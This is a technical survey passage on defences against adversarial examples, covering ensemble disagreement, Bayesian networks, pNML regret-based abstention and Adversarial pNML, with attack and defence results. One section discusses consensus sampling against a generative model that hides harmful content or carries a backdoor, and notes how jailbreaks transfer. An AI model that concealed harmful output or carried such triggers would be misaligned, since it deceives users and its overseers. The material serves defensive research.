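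Later work weakened that reassurance. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that targeted examples transfer much better if the attacker builds them on a robust network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained networks also produce more transferable examples when the victim has a different design. An attacker can also build examples against several networks at once. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) cites evidence that an example made to fool five models is more likely to fool a sixth. So an attacker who cannot see the defender's ensemble can train a similar one and build examples against it.

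### Attacks on every member at once

A white-box attacker does not need transfer, because the attack can target all the members directly. For linear classifiers, we can calculate how much harder this is than attacking one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, analyse an attacker who moves every input a distance η in the worst direction for one classifier. This shrinks the input's distance to another classifier's decision boundary by η · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. When θ is 90°, the attack has no effect on the second classifier.

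An attacker who knows both classifiers can move the input in a direction halfway between the worst direction for each. If those two directions are at right angles, a move of length η brings the input 0.71η closer to each boundary, so the attacker needs a radius 1.41 times as large to affect both classifiers as much as a direct attack affects one. For n classifiers whose worst directions are all at right angles, the factor is √n, or about 3.2 for ten. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a similar case with specially constructed data, in which two models were vulnerable to different small changes and fooling both required combining them.

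Hsu and colleagues also ran experiments with small decision trees, for which a program can list all the near-best models. They attacked the best tree and tested the others on the same altered inputs. Trees that labelled ordinary data much as the best tree did were usually fooled too, while trees that labelled it differently kept more of their accuracy. They propose switching to another tree after discovering an attack, but a learner could also use these differences to abstain. They argue that finding one change that fools many diverse trees takes a lot of computation, and that such a change may not exist.

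Neural networks did much worse in *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested Bayesian neural networks, which replace a single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights that depends on the training data. Drawing networks from this distribution is a more principled way to sample hypotheses than training repeatedly. The most exact sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), is practical only for networks with at most a few hundred thousand parameters.

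Feng and colleagues attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an input in small steps that increase the model's error. They took 40 steps, each against the average prediction of ten sampled networks, and then tested the final input on the average prediction of 100. With HMC, robust accuracy was 0.6% on handwritten digits and 6.7% on clothing images. A single ordinary network of the same design scored 1.1% and 8.0%. An earlier paper had reported 97% for HMC on digits, but Feng and colleagues traced this to errors in its attack code and measured 2.2% after correcting them.

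They then let the system refuse the inputs about which it was most uncertain. Half the test inputs were ordinary and half were adversarial. The attacker spent 40 steps making the prediction wrong and 40 more making the system less uncertain. The score was the accuracy on answered inputs, averaged over refusal rates from 0% to 99%. Perfect detection would score 87.5%, random refusal 50%, and refusing all the ordinary inputs first 12.5%. Three faster approximations to HMC scored between 17% and 29%, so they refused mostly ordinary inputs. HMC scored 60% on digits and 41% on clothing.

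The HMC result on digits suggests that better sampling can preserve some useful disagreement, though far too little for security. The refusal rule was based on the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, which includes noise in the data as well as uncertainty about the model. Feng and colleagues found no advantage in using only the uncertainty about the model.

Several groups have trained ensemble members to be less alike. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) reduced the transfer of both targeted and untargeted attacks between members. But *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) showed with pairs of networks that reducing transfer is not enough, since each member may still be easy to fool directly.

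### Training networks to disagree

A learner can search for different hypotheses instead of relying on random starting weights to produce them. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) trained networks to label ordinary examples correctly while disagreeing on randomly altered copies. The system refused an input if the networks ranked the possible labels too differently. However, random changes are a poor substitute for an attacker's choices. Two methods from 2022 use unlabelled data to find more meaningful disagreements.

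Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses one network with several outputs, called heads. Training fits every head to the labelled data and pushes the heads' predictions on a separate set of unlabelled inputs toward statistical independence. They chose independence rather than constant disagreement because a head could always contradict another by using the same feature in reverse. If all the cows in the training data stand on grass and all the camels on sand, one head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. Labelling a single image of a cow in the desert then shows which head to use.

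On the bird pictures, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest group, compared with 36.0% for the better of two independently trained networks. In a simple two-dimensional problem, 20 heads covered the range of linear classifiers that fit the data. This is much closer to sampling the whole version space, and it takes about twice the computation of ordinary training.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. The first is an ordinary classifier. The second must fit the same training data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs from elsewhere. For two labels, each unlabelled input adds the penalty

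−log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to each label. The sum in brackets is the chance that labels drawn independently from the two networks differ. If both networks give label 1 a probability of 90%, the sum is 0.18. If they are equally confident of opposite labels, it is 0.82 and the penalty is much smaller. Rejectron also looks for a rival that fits the training data and disagrees elsewhere, but its guarantee requires the best rival in the hypothesis class, while this training may miss it.

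Pagliardini and colleagues tested the method on digits whose colour matched their label in training but was random in testing. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on the colour and scored 12.3%, while the better of two networks trained to disagree scored 90.2%. On photographs unlike the training data, ordinary ensembles often gave a label with more than 90% confidence, while the confidence of an ensemble of four networks trained with the method was mostly below 70%. On photographs like the training data, this ensemble's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for an ordinary ensemble.

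The choice of unlabelled data matters greatly. In another test, each image joined a digit to a car or truck. Either half was enough to predict the label in training, but only the vehicle mattered in testing. The method scored 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but only 58.0% when they contained no cars or trucks. Guessing would score 50%. The second network can also take a shortcut by learning to tell the unlabelled images from the training images and disagreeing only on the unlabelled ones.

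An adversary's inputs don't have to resemble the unlabelled data. The main experiments in both papers use naturally misleading data and do not include an attacker who tries to make all the hypotheses agree on a wrong label.

### Agreement between models that generate text

Two language models rarely write exactly the same answer, so simple voting does not work. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare the probabilities that several models give to the same output. They are concerned about a model that hides something harmful in a normal-looking answer, such as a security flaw in a long program. Inspecting the answer may not reveal the harmful part, but the answer is suspicious if only one model was at all likely to produce it.

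The algorithm takes k models, the number s of them that the user assumes are safe, and a limit of R attempts. It does not need to know which models are safe.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output for the prompt.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Return the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
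4. Otherwise try again, and abstain after R failed attempts.

In an example with three models, two of them assumed safe, the models assign an output probabilities of 0.010, 0.009 and 0.008, and the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.0085/0.009, or 94%. If an unsafe model instead assigns its output a probability of 0.9 and the other two assign it one in a million, the algorithm accepts it with a probability of about three in a million.

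Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe outputs, their algorithm returns one with probability at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Nobody has to define the unsafe set in advance. If each of those s models produces an unsafe output once in a million times and R is 5, the limit is five in a million. But if the models assumed safe share a fault, the algorithm can reproduce it without violating the bound. The guarantee also covers only one call at a time, so the risk adds up with repeated use.

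The abstention rate depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two safe models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, or 12% for R = 20. With k models, this type of bound requires a majority to be safe. Even harmless language models may overlap very little on long answers, and the algorithm then nearly always abstains.

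A small experiment used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return one of these pictures a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. The unsafe source also gave its own picture a probability of one, which made it easy to spot.

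Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. To defeat the method with a backdoor, an attacker must plant a hidden trigger in more than k − s of the models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and the same prompt often works on many models, much as adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. It records the acceptance probabilities of failed attempts and uses them to guarantee an eventual answer. However, the analysis by Kalai and colleagues implies that, without further assumptions, a sampler that always answers cannot guarantee a risk below 1/Z times the average risk of the s safest models, where Z is the chance that one attempt of the original algorithm succeeds. If the models overlap so little that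 Z is one in a thousand, that factor is a thousand.

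## The min-max predictor and experiments that refit the network to each label

An ensemble can miss a disagreement because none of its members happens to label the input differently. Predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML) searches for the disagreement directly. For each possible label, it fits the model to the training data plus the test input with that label, then compares how well the model can fit each label.

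### A reference learner that knows the label

*Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data* (Fogel and Feder, 2018) uses the **individual setting**, which assumes nothing about how inputs and labels arise. The test label may even be chosen by an adversary who knows the learner's method. No learner can guarantee a small loss here, so Fogel and Feder measure how far a learner falls behind a reference learner with an unfair advantage.

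The learner gives each label y a probability q(y), and its log loss is −ln q(y) when y is the true label. The loss is about 0.01 if the learner gave the true label a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

The reference learner has the true label of the test input but must use the same hypothesis class. It also has no information about which example is the test example. With that information, it could ignore the training data and pick the hypothesis that best fits the test label, and no learner could compete with it. It therefore adds the test input and its true label to the training data and chooses the hypothesis that gives all the labels together the highest probability.

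Let p(y) be the probability that this hypothesis gives to the test label y. The **regret** is the learner's log loss minus the reference learner's:

regret = −ln q(y) − (−ln p(y)) = ln( p(y) / q(y) ).

### One fit for each label

The learner does not know which label the reference learner would add, so it tries them all.

1. Add the test input to the training data with label y, and fit a hypothesis to the enlarged set.
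2. Keep p(y), the probability that this hypothesis gives to y on the test input.
3. Repeat for every label, then divide each p(y) by the sum of them all.

The result is the pNML predictor:

q(y) = p(y) / Σ p(y′), with regret ln Σ p(y′).

The regret of pNML is the same whichever label is true, because p(y) cancels out. Any other predictor's probabilities must also add up to 1, so it gives at least one label less probability than pNML does, and its regret is higher than pNML's if that label is true. pNML is therefore the min-max solution, the predictor with the smallest worst-case regret.

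Suppose there are two labels. When the learner adds the input to the training data with the first label, the best hypothesis gives that label a probability of 0.99. When it adds the input with the second label instead, the best hypothesis gives that label a probability of only 0.01. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the regret is ln 1 = 0 and pNML predicts 0.99 and 0.01.

If the fits give 0.95 and 0.90 instead, the sum is 1.85 and the regret is ln 1.85, or about 0.62. The data support either label, and pNML predicts 0.51 and 0.49. An ordinary classifier might have predicted 0.95 and 0.05 for the same input. If the second label were true, the classifier's regret would be ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9.

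Regret is never negative, because a label's own fit gives it at least as much probability as any other label's fit does. The maximum for K labels is ln K, reached when every label fits perfectly. If hypotheses can only give probabilities of 0 or 1 and a failed fit counts as 0, the calculation becomes the two-fit test. The threshold learner can fit both labels at the input 0.28, where the regret is ln 2, but only one at 0.40, where the regret is 0.

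### Abstaining when regret is high

Fogel and Feder suggest that a learner can use regret to detect inputs it cannot predict reliably. For an abstention rule, the user picks a cutoff and the learner abstains on every input whose regret is above it. With a cutoff of 0.4, it would answer in the first case above and abstain in the second. The user can set the cutoff by measuring regret on ordinary inputs and deciding on how many of them the learner may abstain.

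*Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Zhou and Levine, 2020), which uses the name CNML for pNML, shows that refitting can reveal uncertainty that a classifier's ordinary confidence misses. Zhou and Levine fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to points in the plane. It confidently labelled a test point far from the training data. When they refitted it with the test point given each label in turn, both labels proved consistent with the training data, and pNML gave them nearly equal probabilities.

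However, low regret does not prove that an answer is correct, whereas unanimity does when the problem is realizable. Suppose the network fitted to a wrong label gives that label a probability of 0.95, while the network fitted to the true label gives the true label only 0.10. The sum is 1.05 and the regret is about 0.05, so the learner answers with the wrong label. The min-max guarantee still holds because the learner's log loss, 2.35, is close to the reference learner's, 2.30, even though both losses are high.

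The guarantee also does not ensure that the predictor learns from its data. Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, found that pNML and a related predictor might fail on some simple hypothesis classes that an ordinary learner can handle. They now favour a criterion they had considered in 2018 but could not solve. The learner predicts the label of each of N examples from the other N − 1, and the criterion is the average regret over all N predictions. For a class of VC dimension d, they prove that a learner can keep this average to about d · ln(N)/N, which is about 0.009 for d = 10 and N = 10,000. The average can stay low even if the learner does very badly on one example, so the new criterion is less useful against an adversary who sends a single bad input.

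### Deep pNML

In *Deep pNML*, Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019) made an early attempt to apply the predictor to neural networks. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each test image and each of the ten labels, they added the image to the training data with that label and continued training for ten passes through the data. They updated only the last block of layers and the final layer, about 37,500 parameters in all.

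The experiments use base-10 logarithms for regret, so the maximum for ten labels is 1.0, and fits of 0.95 and 0.90 would have a regret of 0.27. On ordinary test images, low regret was a good sign that the network was right. About 70% of the images had a regret below 0.23, and pNML labelled 99% of those correctly, compared with 92% of all images. Refitting barely changed accuracy, but it made very large losses much rarer.

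For the attack test, Bibas and colleagues altered 500 images with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases a network's error. They computed the changes on a different network, ResNet-32, and relied on them to fool the tested network too. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the largest ε, 0.05, is about 6 brightness levels out of 255.

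| ε | Accuracy, original network | Accuracy, pNML | Accuracy, reference learner | Mean regret | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 99% | 0.15 | – |
| 0.001 | 88% | 87% | 96% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.005 | 77% | 77% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 68% | 69% | 86% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 26% | 27% | 53% | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The detection score measures how much the distribution of regret on attacked or unfamiliar images differs from that on ordinary images, and is zero when the two are identical. Photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, scored 2.95, and random noise scored 3.58. Even the strongest attack scored 0.67, so attacked images were much harder to detect than unfamiliar ones.

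Mean regret rose with the stronger attacks, but too slowly for a good abstention rule to be based on it. At ε = 0.01 the network mislabelled almost a third of the images, yet their mean regret of 0.22 was below the cutoff that accepted 70% of ordinary images. The weakest attack caused errors without raising mean regret.

The reference learner's results suggest why. It trained on each attacked image with the true label, but at the strongest attack the true label was then the most probable one for only 53% of the images. Regret is low when a wrong label fits well and the true label fits badly, as in the example of 0.95 and 0.10.

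pNML was at least less confident in its errors. At ε = 0.05 its mean log loss was 1.72 in base 10, compared with 3.22 for the original network. These losses correspond to probabilities for the true label of about 2% and 0.06%. But the attacker in this test did not know the network or the defence and took only one step, so the results say little about how the method would fare against an adaptive attack.

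### Networks that can fit any label

Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi (2024), in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*, tested what happens to pNML when a large network can memorise the added example whatever its label. They took 20 images from each of three collections, one of them the CIFAR-10 test set, and paired each image with each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels. For each of the 600 pairs, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the full training set plus that pair.

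The network gave nearly every added label a probability close to 1. The ten probabilities for an image therefore summed to about 10, its regret was close to the maximum of ln 10, and pNML gave each label about 10%. This happened for both ordinary and unfamiliar images, so no cutoff on regret could separate the two. Ng and colleagues call the resulting predictions useless for any task.

Deep pNML avoided this because its refits started from the trained network, ran briefly and changed only the last layers. Bibas's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024), measured how regret on CIFAR-10 depends on how many layers the refit may change. Regret again uses base-10 logarithms.

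| Layers refitted | Accuracy | Mean log loss | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 0.203 | 0 |
| Last two | 92.1% | 0.173 | 0.14 |
| All seven | 91.3% | 0.244 | 0.23 |

If the refit can change nothing, every label keeps its original probability, so the probabilities sum to 1 and the regret is zero for every input. If the refit trains the network from scratch, the regret is near its maximum for every input. The score is informative only between these extremes, and the user has to decide how much the refit can change. Bibas concludes that the hypothesis class needs careful design.

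Regret also depends on how the original network was trained. In another Deep pNML experiment, Bibas and colleagues trained a network without the usual measures against memorisation. Its mean regret on CIFAR-10 test images was 0.49 when all the training labels were correct and 0.81 when a fifth of them were random. A cutoff chosen for one network may therefore be far too strict or too lenient for another.

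A learner can also penalise refits that move far from the original network, instead of freezing layers. In Zhou and Levine's logistic regression, a penalty on large weights made pNML less cautious away from the training data. Ng and colleagues penalise changes to the weights and to the predictions on training examples. They warn that this can be too restrictive when the network is overconfident, because the refit then cannot raise the probability of an unlikely label. To loosen the restriction, they soften the network's probabilities by an amount they tuned separately for each dataset, using images from outside the training categories.

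### Refitting only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier is a linear classifier applied to features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. Bibas's thesis freezes the earlier layers and retrains only the last one for each possible label, which limits what the refit can memorise and saves computation.

Bibas tested this on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and pictures from outside its categories. In one test, the outside pictures were scenes such as bridges. At a cutoff that let through 10% of the scenes, the method accepted and correctly labelled 92% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 67% for the best competing methods and 44% for refusing images based on the network's highest probability. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the method reached 67% and the best competitor 40%. But when the ordinary inputs were photographs of faces and the unfamiliar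 ones were random noise, a method that had trained on images from outside the face collection did better.

Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removed the retraining altogether. They use a formula that estimates how the last layer would change if the learner added the test input with a given label. If the original network gives label i the probability pᵢ, the regret is

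ln Σ pᵢ / (pᵢ + pᵢˢ · (1 − pᵢ)).

The number s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the features of the test input. It is near 0 if those features point in a direction where the training features vary a lot, and near 1 if they point in a direction the training data hardly cover. The regret is zero at s = 0. For two labels with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the regret rises to 0.16 at s = 0.5 and 0.29 at s = 1.

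Bibas and colleagues ran 74 tests with several networks and collections of unfamiliar images, and the regret score improved on existing detectors in nearly all of them. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on images of house numbers, AUROC was 82.6% using the network's highest probability and 96.2% using regret. Some existing detectors were already close to perfect, so they had less room to improve. On the same test, combining the Gram detector with regret raised AUROC from 97.3% to 98.4%.

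None of these images came from an attacker, and the formula has a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Bibas and colleagues note that regret is zero whenever the network gives one label a probability of 1, whatever the features are. With s = 0.5, probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001 give a regret of only 0.01. A confidently mislabelled image like the panda could therefore have low regret.

The formula also misses some of what the full calculation can detect. In a demonstration on iris flower measurements, the single-layer score was low in regions far from the decision boundary, even though they contained no training points. In Zhou and Levine's full refits, both labels had been plausible in such regions. The thesis explains that the formula takes only one step toward the refitted solution instead of computing it exactly.

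Freezing the earlier layers creates another vulnerability, which also affects the version that retrains the last layer. If a small change to an image gives it the features of another category, the last layer's input looks like that of an ordinary member of that category. The wrong label then fits well and the true label fits badly, so regret is low.

### The cost of one refit per label

pNML retrains the network for every possible label of every test input, whereas ordinary prediction runs it once. Zhou and Levine timed this for VGG16, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Each pass of retraining took 102 seconds per image, compared with 0.0013 seconds for an ordinary prediction. The learner must also keep the whole training set available. Retraining only the last layer takes less computation, but Bibas's thesis reports 26 seconds per image for 100 labels, with all 100 refits running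 in parallel on one graphics processor.

Zhou and Levine reduced the time to 0.37 seconds by summarizing the training data as a bell-shaped probability distribution over the network's weights. Each refit then has to balance only the new example against that distribution. On badly blurred or otherwise corrupted images, the method's probabilities matched the network's accuracy better than those of the methods they compared it with. On ordinary images it was slightly underconfident, so an abstention rule based on its confidence would refuse more of them.

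Influence functions estimate how adding one example would change a fit, without refitting. *Efficient Data-Dependent Learnability* (Fogel, Shapira and Feder, 2020) used them to approximate pNML and found that the approximation could detect unfamiliar images effectively. A later version by Ng and colleagues took 0.016 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a ResNet-18, about 15 times faster than their implementation of Zhou and Levine's method. On CIFAR-10 images, its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those from actual penalised refits, but the match was much worse on handwritten digits, the images least like the training data.

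In a standard set of detection tests, Ng and colleagues' method beat all 20 competitors for networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 it ranked in the middle, with an AUROC of about 79%. These tests again used unfamiliar images and no attacker. *Utilizing Adversarial Targeted Attacks to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Pesso, Bibas and Feder, 2021) addressed adversarial examples. Its method alters the input toward each label rather than refitting the network.

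## Experiments with a targeted attack toward every label

Pesso and colleagues alter the input instead of refitting the network to every label. Their method, Adversarial pNML, makes a weak targeted attack toward each label and compares how probable the labels become. They apply it only to adversarially trained networks, because on other networks these attacks would cause too many errors on ordinary images.

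### One small step toward each label

For a test input x, the method works as follows.

1. Pick a label y and compute how a small change to each pixel would affect L(x, y), the network's log loss if y were the true label.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed amount λ in the direction that lowers this loss: x_y = x − λ · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).
3. Run the network on x_y and record p(y), the probability it gives to y.
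4. Repeat from the original input for every other label, then divide each p(y) by the sum of them all.

The prediction is the label with the highest result. As in pNML, the regret is ln Σ p(y).

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.70 and "cat" 0.30. A step toward "dog" raises its probability only to 0.75, but a step toward "cat" raises its probability to 0.85. The method divides each of these by their sum, 1.60, and predicts "cat" with 0.53 and "dog" with 0.47, which corrects the network's mistake. For an unaltered picture of a cat, the two steps might give 0.98 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", and the method would predict "cat" with 0.83.

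This method would not help a linear classifier with two labels. The two steps would change its score by the same amount in opposite directions, so the label that was ahead at the start would stay ahead. The method can change an answer only if the network's response is curved, so that one label's score rises more from its step than the other's does.

### Altered inputs in place of rival classifiers

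In the basic method, the hypotheses are different classifiers that fit the training data, whereas in Adversarial pNML they are different versions of the input, all given to one network. Adversarial pNML does not use the training data again, so the regret reflects how close the input is to that network's decision boundary, not whether the training data determine the input's label.

In the earlier example with straight lines, the method would have labelled the undetermined point (1, 10) positive, because a small step from there would not have reached the chosen boundary.

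The min-max guarantee still holds, but it means less because the reference learner can now use the true label only to move the input by λ.

Adversarial pNML also never abstains, even when two labels are almost tied. Adding a refusal rule would take almost no extra computation, since the sum of the probabilities already gives the regret. In the cat example, the regret is 0.47 for the altered picture and 0.17 for the unaltered one, so with a cutoff of 0.3 the method would refuse only the altered picture. Pesso and colleagues suggested detecting attacks this way but left it to future work, as did Bibas's thesis in December 2024. In the closest test in this line of research, by Bibas and colleagues with refitted networks, regret detected attacked images poorly.

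### Why the true label might gain more

Pesso and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that a strong attack leaves little room to make the wrong label more probable. PGD takes many small steps, so it tends to stop near a local maximum of that label's probability. The defender's step toward the wrong label then barely raises its probability, while a step toward the true label can still make the true label more probable.

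The other explanation is that the attack overshoots. If the wrong label is probable only in a small region of inputs, a single large step toward it may go past that region. The true label is probable over a larger region, so a large step toward it is more likely to succeed.

They illustrated both mechanisms with points in the plane. Points with label 0 formed a cluster at the centre, and those with label 1 lay around a circle of radius 2. They trained a small network on attacks with a radius of 0.5, then attacked it with a radius of 0.95 and used λ = 0.6. At one attacked point, the probability of label 0 was already at its maximum, so only the step toward the true label helped. At another, the step toward label 0 went in the wrong direction. These two points show that the mechanisms can occur, but not how often they do in image networks.

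The tests on CIFAR-10 photographs give some support to the first explanation. The method raised robust accuracy from 62.7% to 67.2% against PGD, but lowered it from 69.9% to 69.5% against a one-step attack, which is less likely to reach a local maximum.

The evidence for overshoot is weaker. Pesso and colleagues replaced the defender's single step of 0.03 with several smaller ones, which should overshoot less. Robust accuracy against PGD fell from 67.26% with one step to 66.89% with two and 66.86% with four. The drop is in the predicted direction but amounts to only about 40 images in a test set of 10,000. The four-step version also kept most of the gain over the network alone, so overshoot seems to explain only a small part of that gain.

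### Results on three image collections

The tests used networks with three kinds of adversarial training. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Pesso and colleagues trained a small convolutional network themselves. For CIFAR-10, they used a larger network that Carmon and others had trained with extra unlabelled images. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they used a ResNet-50 and restricted the test to 100 categories. Every radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each robust accuracy in the table is the lowest they reported for that system under any attack.

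| Images and radius | Unaltered images, network alone | Unaltered images, with the method | Robust accuracy, network alone | Robust accuracy, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 89.7% | 88.1% | 62.7% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 69.1% | 69.3% | 42.9% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 69.1% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 19.0% |

The last row covers only 100 images, one per category, so the gain of three percentage points amounts to three images. The test at 4/255 used 5,000 images, but its figures come from standard attacks that were not adapted to the defence. In a separate plot for an adaptive attack on ImageNet, the method had an advantage at radii of 0.016 (about 4/255) and above, and the largest gain was 6.4 points at 0.024.

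An adaptive attacker needs to know how changing the input affects the final prediction after the defender's steps. Attackers usually find this out by computing gradients through the whole calculation. This works badly here because the sign function is flat almost everywhere, so most of the gradient information disappears. Pesso and colleagues therefore ran the defence exactly when making predictions, but treated each input altered by the defence as equal to the original when computing gradients. This approximation ignores how the attacker's changes would redirect the defender's steps.

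They considered two closer approximations. Replacing the sign function with a smooth curve made the gradients vanish, and removing it from the gradient calculation required second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large network. They concluded that their attack was the only viable adaptive attack using gradients.

The results in Bibas's thesis show that measured accuracy depends on the attacker's effort. The thesis's adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps from a single starting point and left accuracy at 68.6%, higher than the 67.3% under ordinary PGD. Bibas calls this attack unsuccessful. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead, so a worse result for the attacker means that the search failed. The 2021 paper used 200 steps and five restarts, and its adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 66.4%. A better search might reduce it further.

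Pesso and colleagues also used HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the labels the system returns, not gradients. With up to 26,000 queries for each of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under this attack was 78.8% for the network alone and 84.8% with the method. They take this as evidence that hiding gradients does not explain all of the gain. But HopSkipJump was much weaker than PGD even against the unprotected network. On ImageNet at a radius of 8/255, it left both systems at 68% accuracy, although PGD had reduced the unprotected network to 16%, so the ImageNet result provides almost no evidence about the defence.

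The baseline for CIFAR-10 is also a little too high. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) reports 60.1% instead of 62.7% for the same network at practically the same radius, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. PGD therefore missed some successful attacks on the network alone, and the attacks on the defended version may have missed some too.

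### Small attacks and running time

The user must choose λ, and Pesso and colleagues recommend a value between half the attacker's radius and the full radius. Setting λ for a stronger attack than the one that occurs can reduce robust accuracy. With λ = 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the method lowered it by 0.6 points against an attacker limited to 0.01, because the defender's step toward a wrong label could be more damaging than the attack. The method raised robust accuracy at larger radii, by as much as 8.8 points at 0.05. The defender's steps can also cause errors when there is no attacker, which would explain the drop from 89.7% to 88.1% on unaltered images.

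With ten labels, the method runs the network once on the original image, computes ten gradients and runs the network ten more times. If there is enough memory, a graphics processor can handle the ten altered images together, so the total time can be close to that of two ordinary runs and one gradient computation. Retraining for every label would take far longer. When there are many labels, the learner can skip the least probable ones and lose only a little robustness.

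### Estimating the attacker's change under each class

If the learner knows how each class generates its inputs, it can replace the small step with an exact estimate of what the attacker did. Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, study this idea for Gaussian classes. An input from class k is the class mean μₖ, plus random noise, plus a change of at most ε to each coordinate. For every class, the learner asks which permitted change would best explain the input if that class were the true one. It subtracts the change and measures what remains:

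cost(k) = Σᵢ max(0, |xᵢ − μₖᵢ| − ε)².

The sum runs over the coordinates i, and the learner predicts the class with the lowest total. Differences of up to ε add nothing to the total, since the attacker could have caused them.

One of their test problems has ten coordinates and a radius of 1. The mean of class A is 2 in one coordinate and 0.5 in the other nine, and the mean of class B is the negative of that. Suppose there is no noise and an attacker starts from the mean of class A and lowers every coordinate by 1, which leaves one coordinate at 1 and nine at −0.5. The squared distance is now 10 to A's mean and 9 to B's, so a rule that picks the nearest mean wrongly chooses B. The likelihood ratio rule answers correctly, because it gives B a penalty of 4 and A a penalty of 0, since the attacker could have caused every difference from A's mean.

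In this problem, the nearest-mean rule errs at least half the time once the radius exceeds about 0.96. With very little noise, the likelihood ratio rule almost never errs at any radius below 2, the largest coordinate of the mean.

Researchers already knew the rule with the lowest error under the worst attack for two such classes. It ignores every coordinate that the attacker could reverse. Puranik and colleagues prove that, with many coordinates and little noise, their rule does about as well under the worst attack. It can do better against weaker attacks because it still uses the small coordinates that the known rule ignores.

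In another of their problems, two coordinates of the mean are 1.1, eighteen are 0.9, and the radius is again 1. The worst-case rule discards the eighteen smaller coordinates, and by their formula it errs about 6% of the time even without an attack. In simulations of this problem, the likelihood ratio rule made fewer errors than the worst-case rule when the attack was weak.

They also proved which attack is worst for their rule. With two classes, the attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε toward the other class's mean, and knowing the random noise does not help. With more classes, an attacker who knows the noise can try the corresponding attack toward each wrong class, and if none succeeds, no attack within the radius will. The measured error is therefore the worst-case error, whereas the tests of Adversarial pNML give only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

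In a simulation with three classes and 20 coordinates, the likelihood ratio rule again did better against weak attacks than a version of the worst-case rule, and the nearest-mean rule worsened quickly as attacks grew stronger. Puranik and colleagues did not test neural networks, for which no such formula describes the inputs of each class.

Their rule always picks a class, but its costs could also be used to decide when to abstain. Without noise, a cost of zero would mean an attacker within the radius could have produced the input from that class's mean. A learner that abstained whenever two classes had zero cost would never be wrong about the original class. Balcan and colleagues require much the same condition for certainty under stability loss. Like the consistent selective strategy, this approach depends on a correct description of the possible classes, but it also requires a limit on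 the attacker.

### Other defences that move the input

Hedge Defense, a method by Wu and colleagues, makes a single change intended to raise the loss of all labels at once. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot all fall. With two labels, the log losses total 1.43 when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and 2.41 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. The method therefore pushes the network toward a more certain answer. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the true label's probability harder to disturb, so the wrong labels lose more probability.

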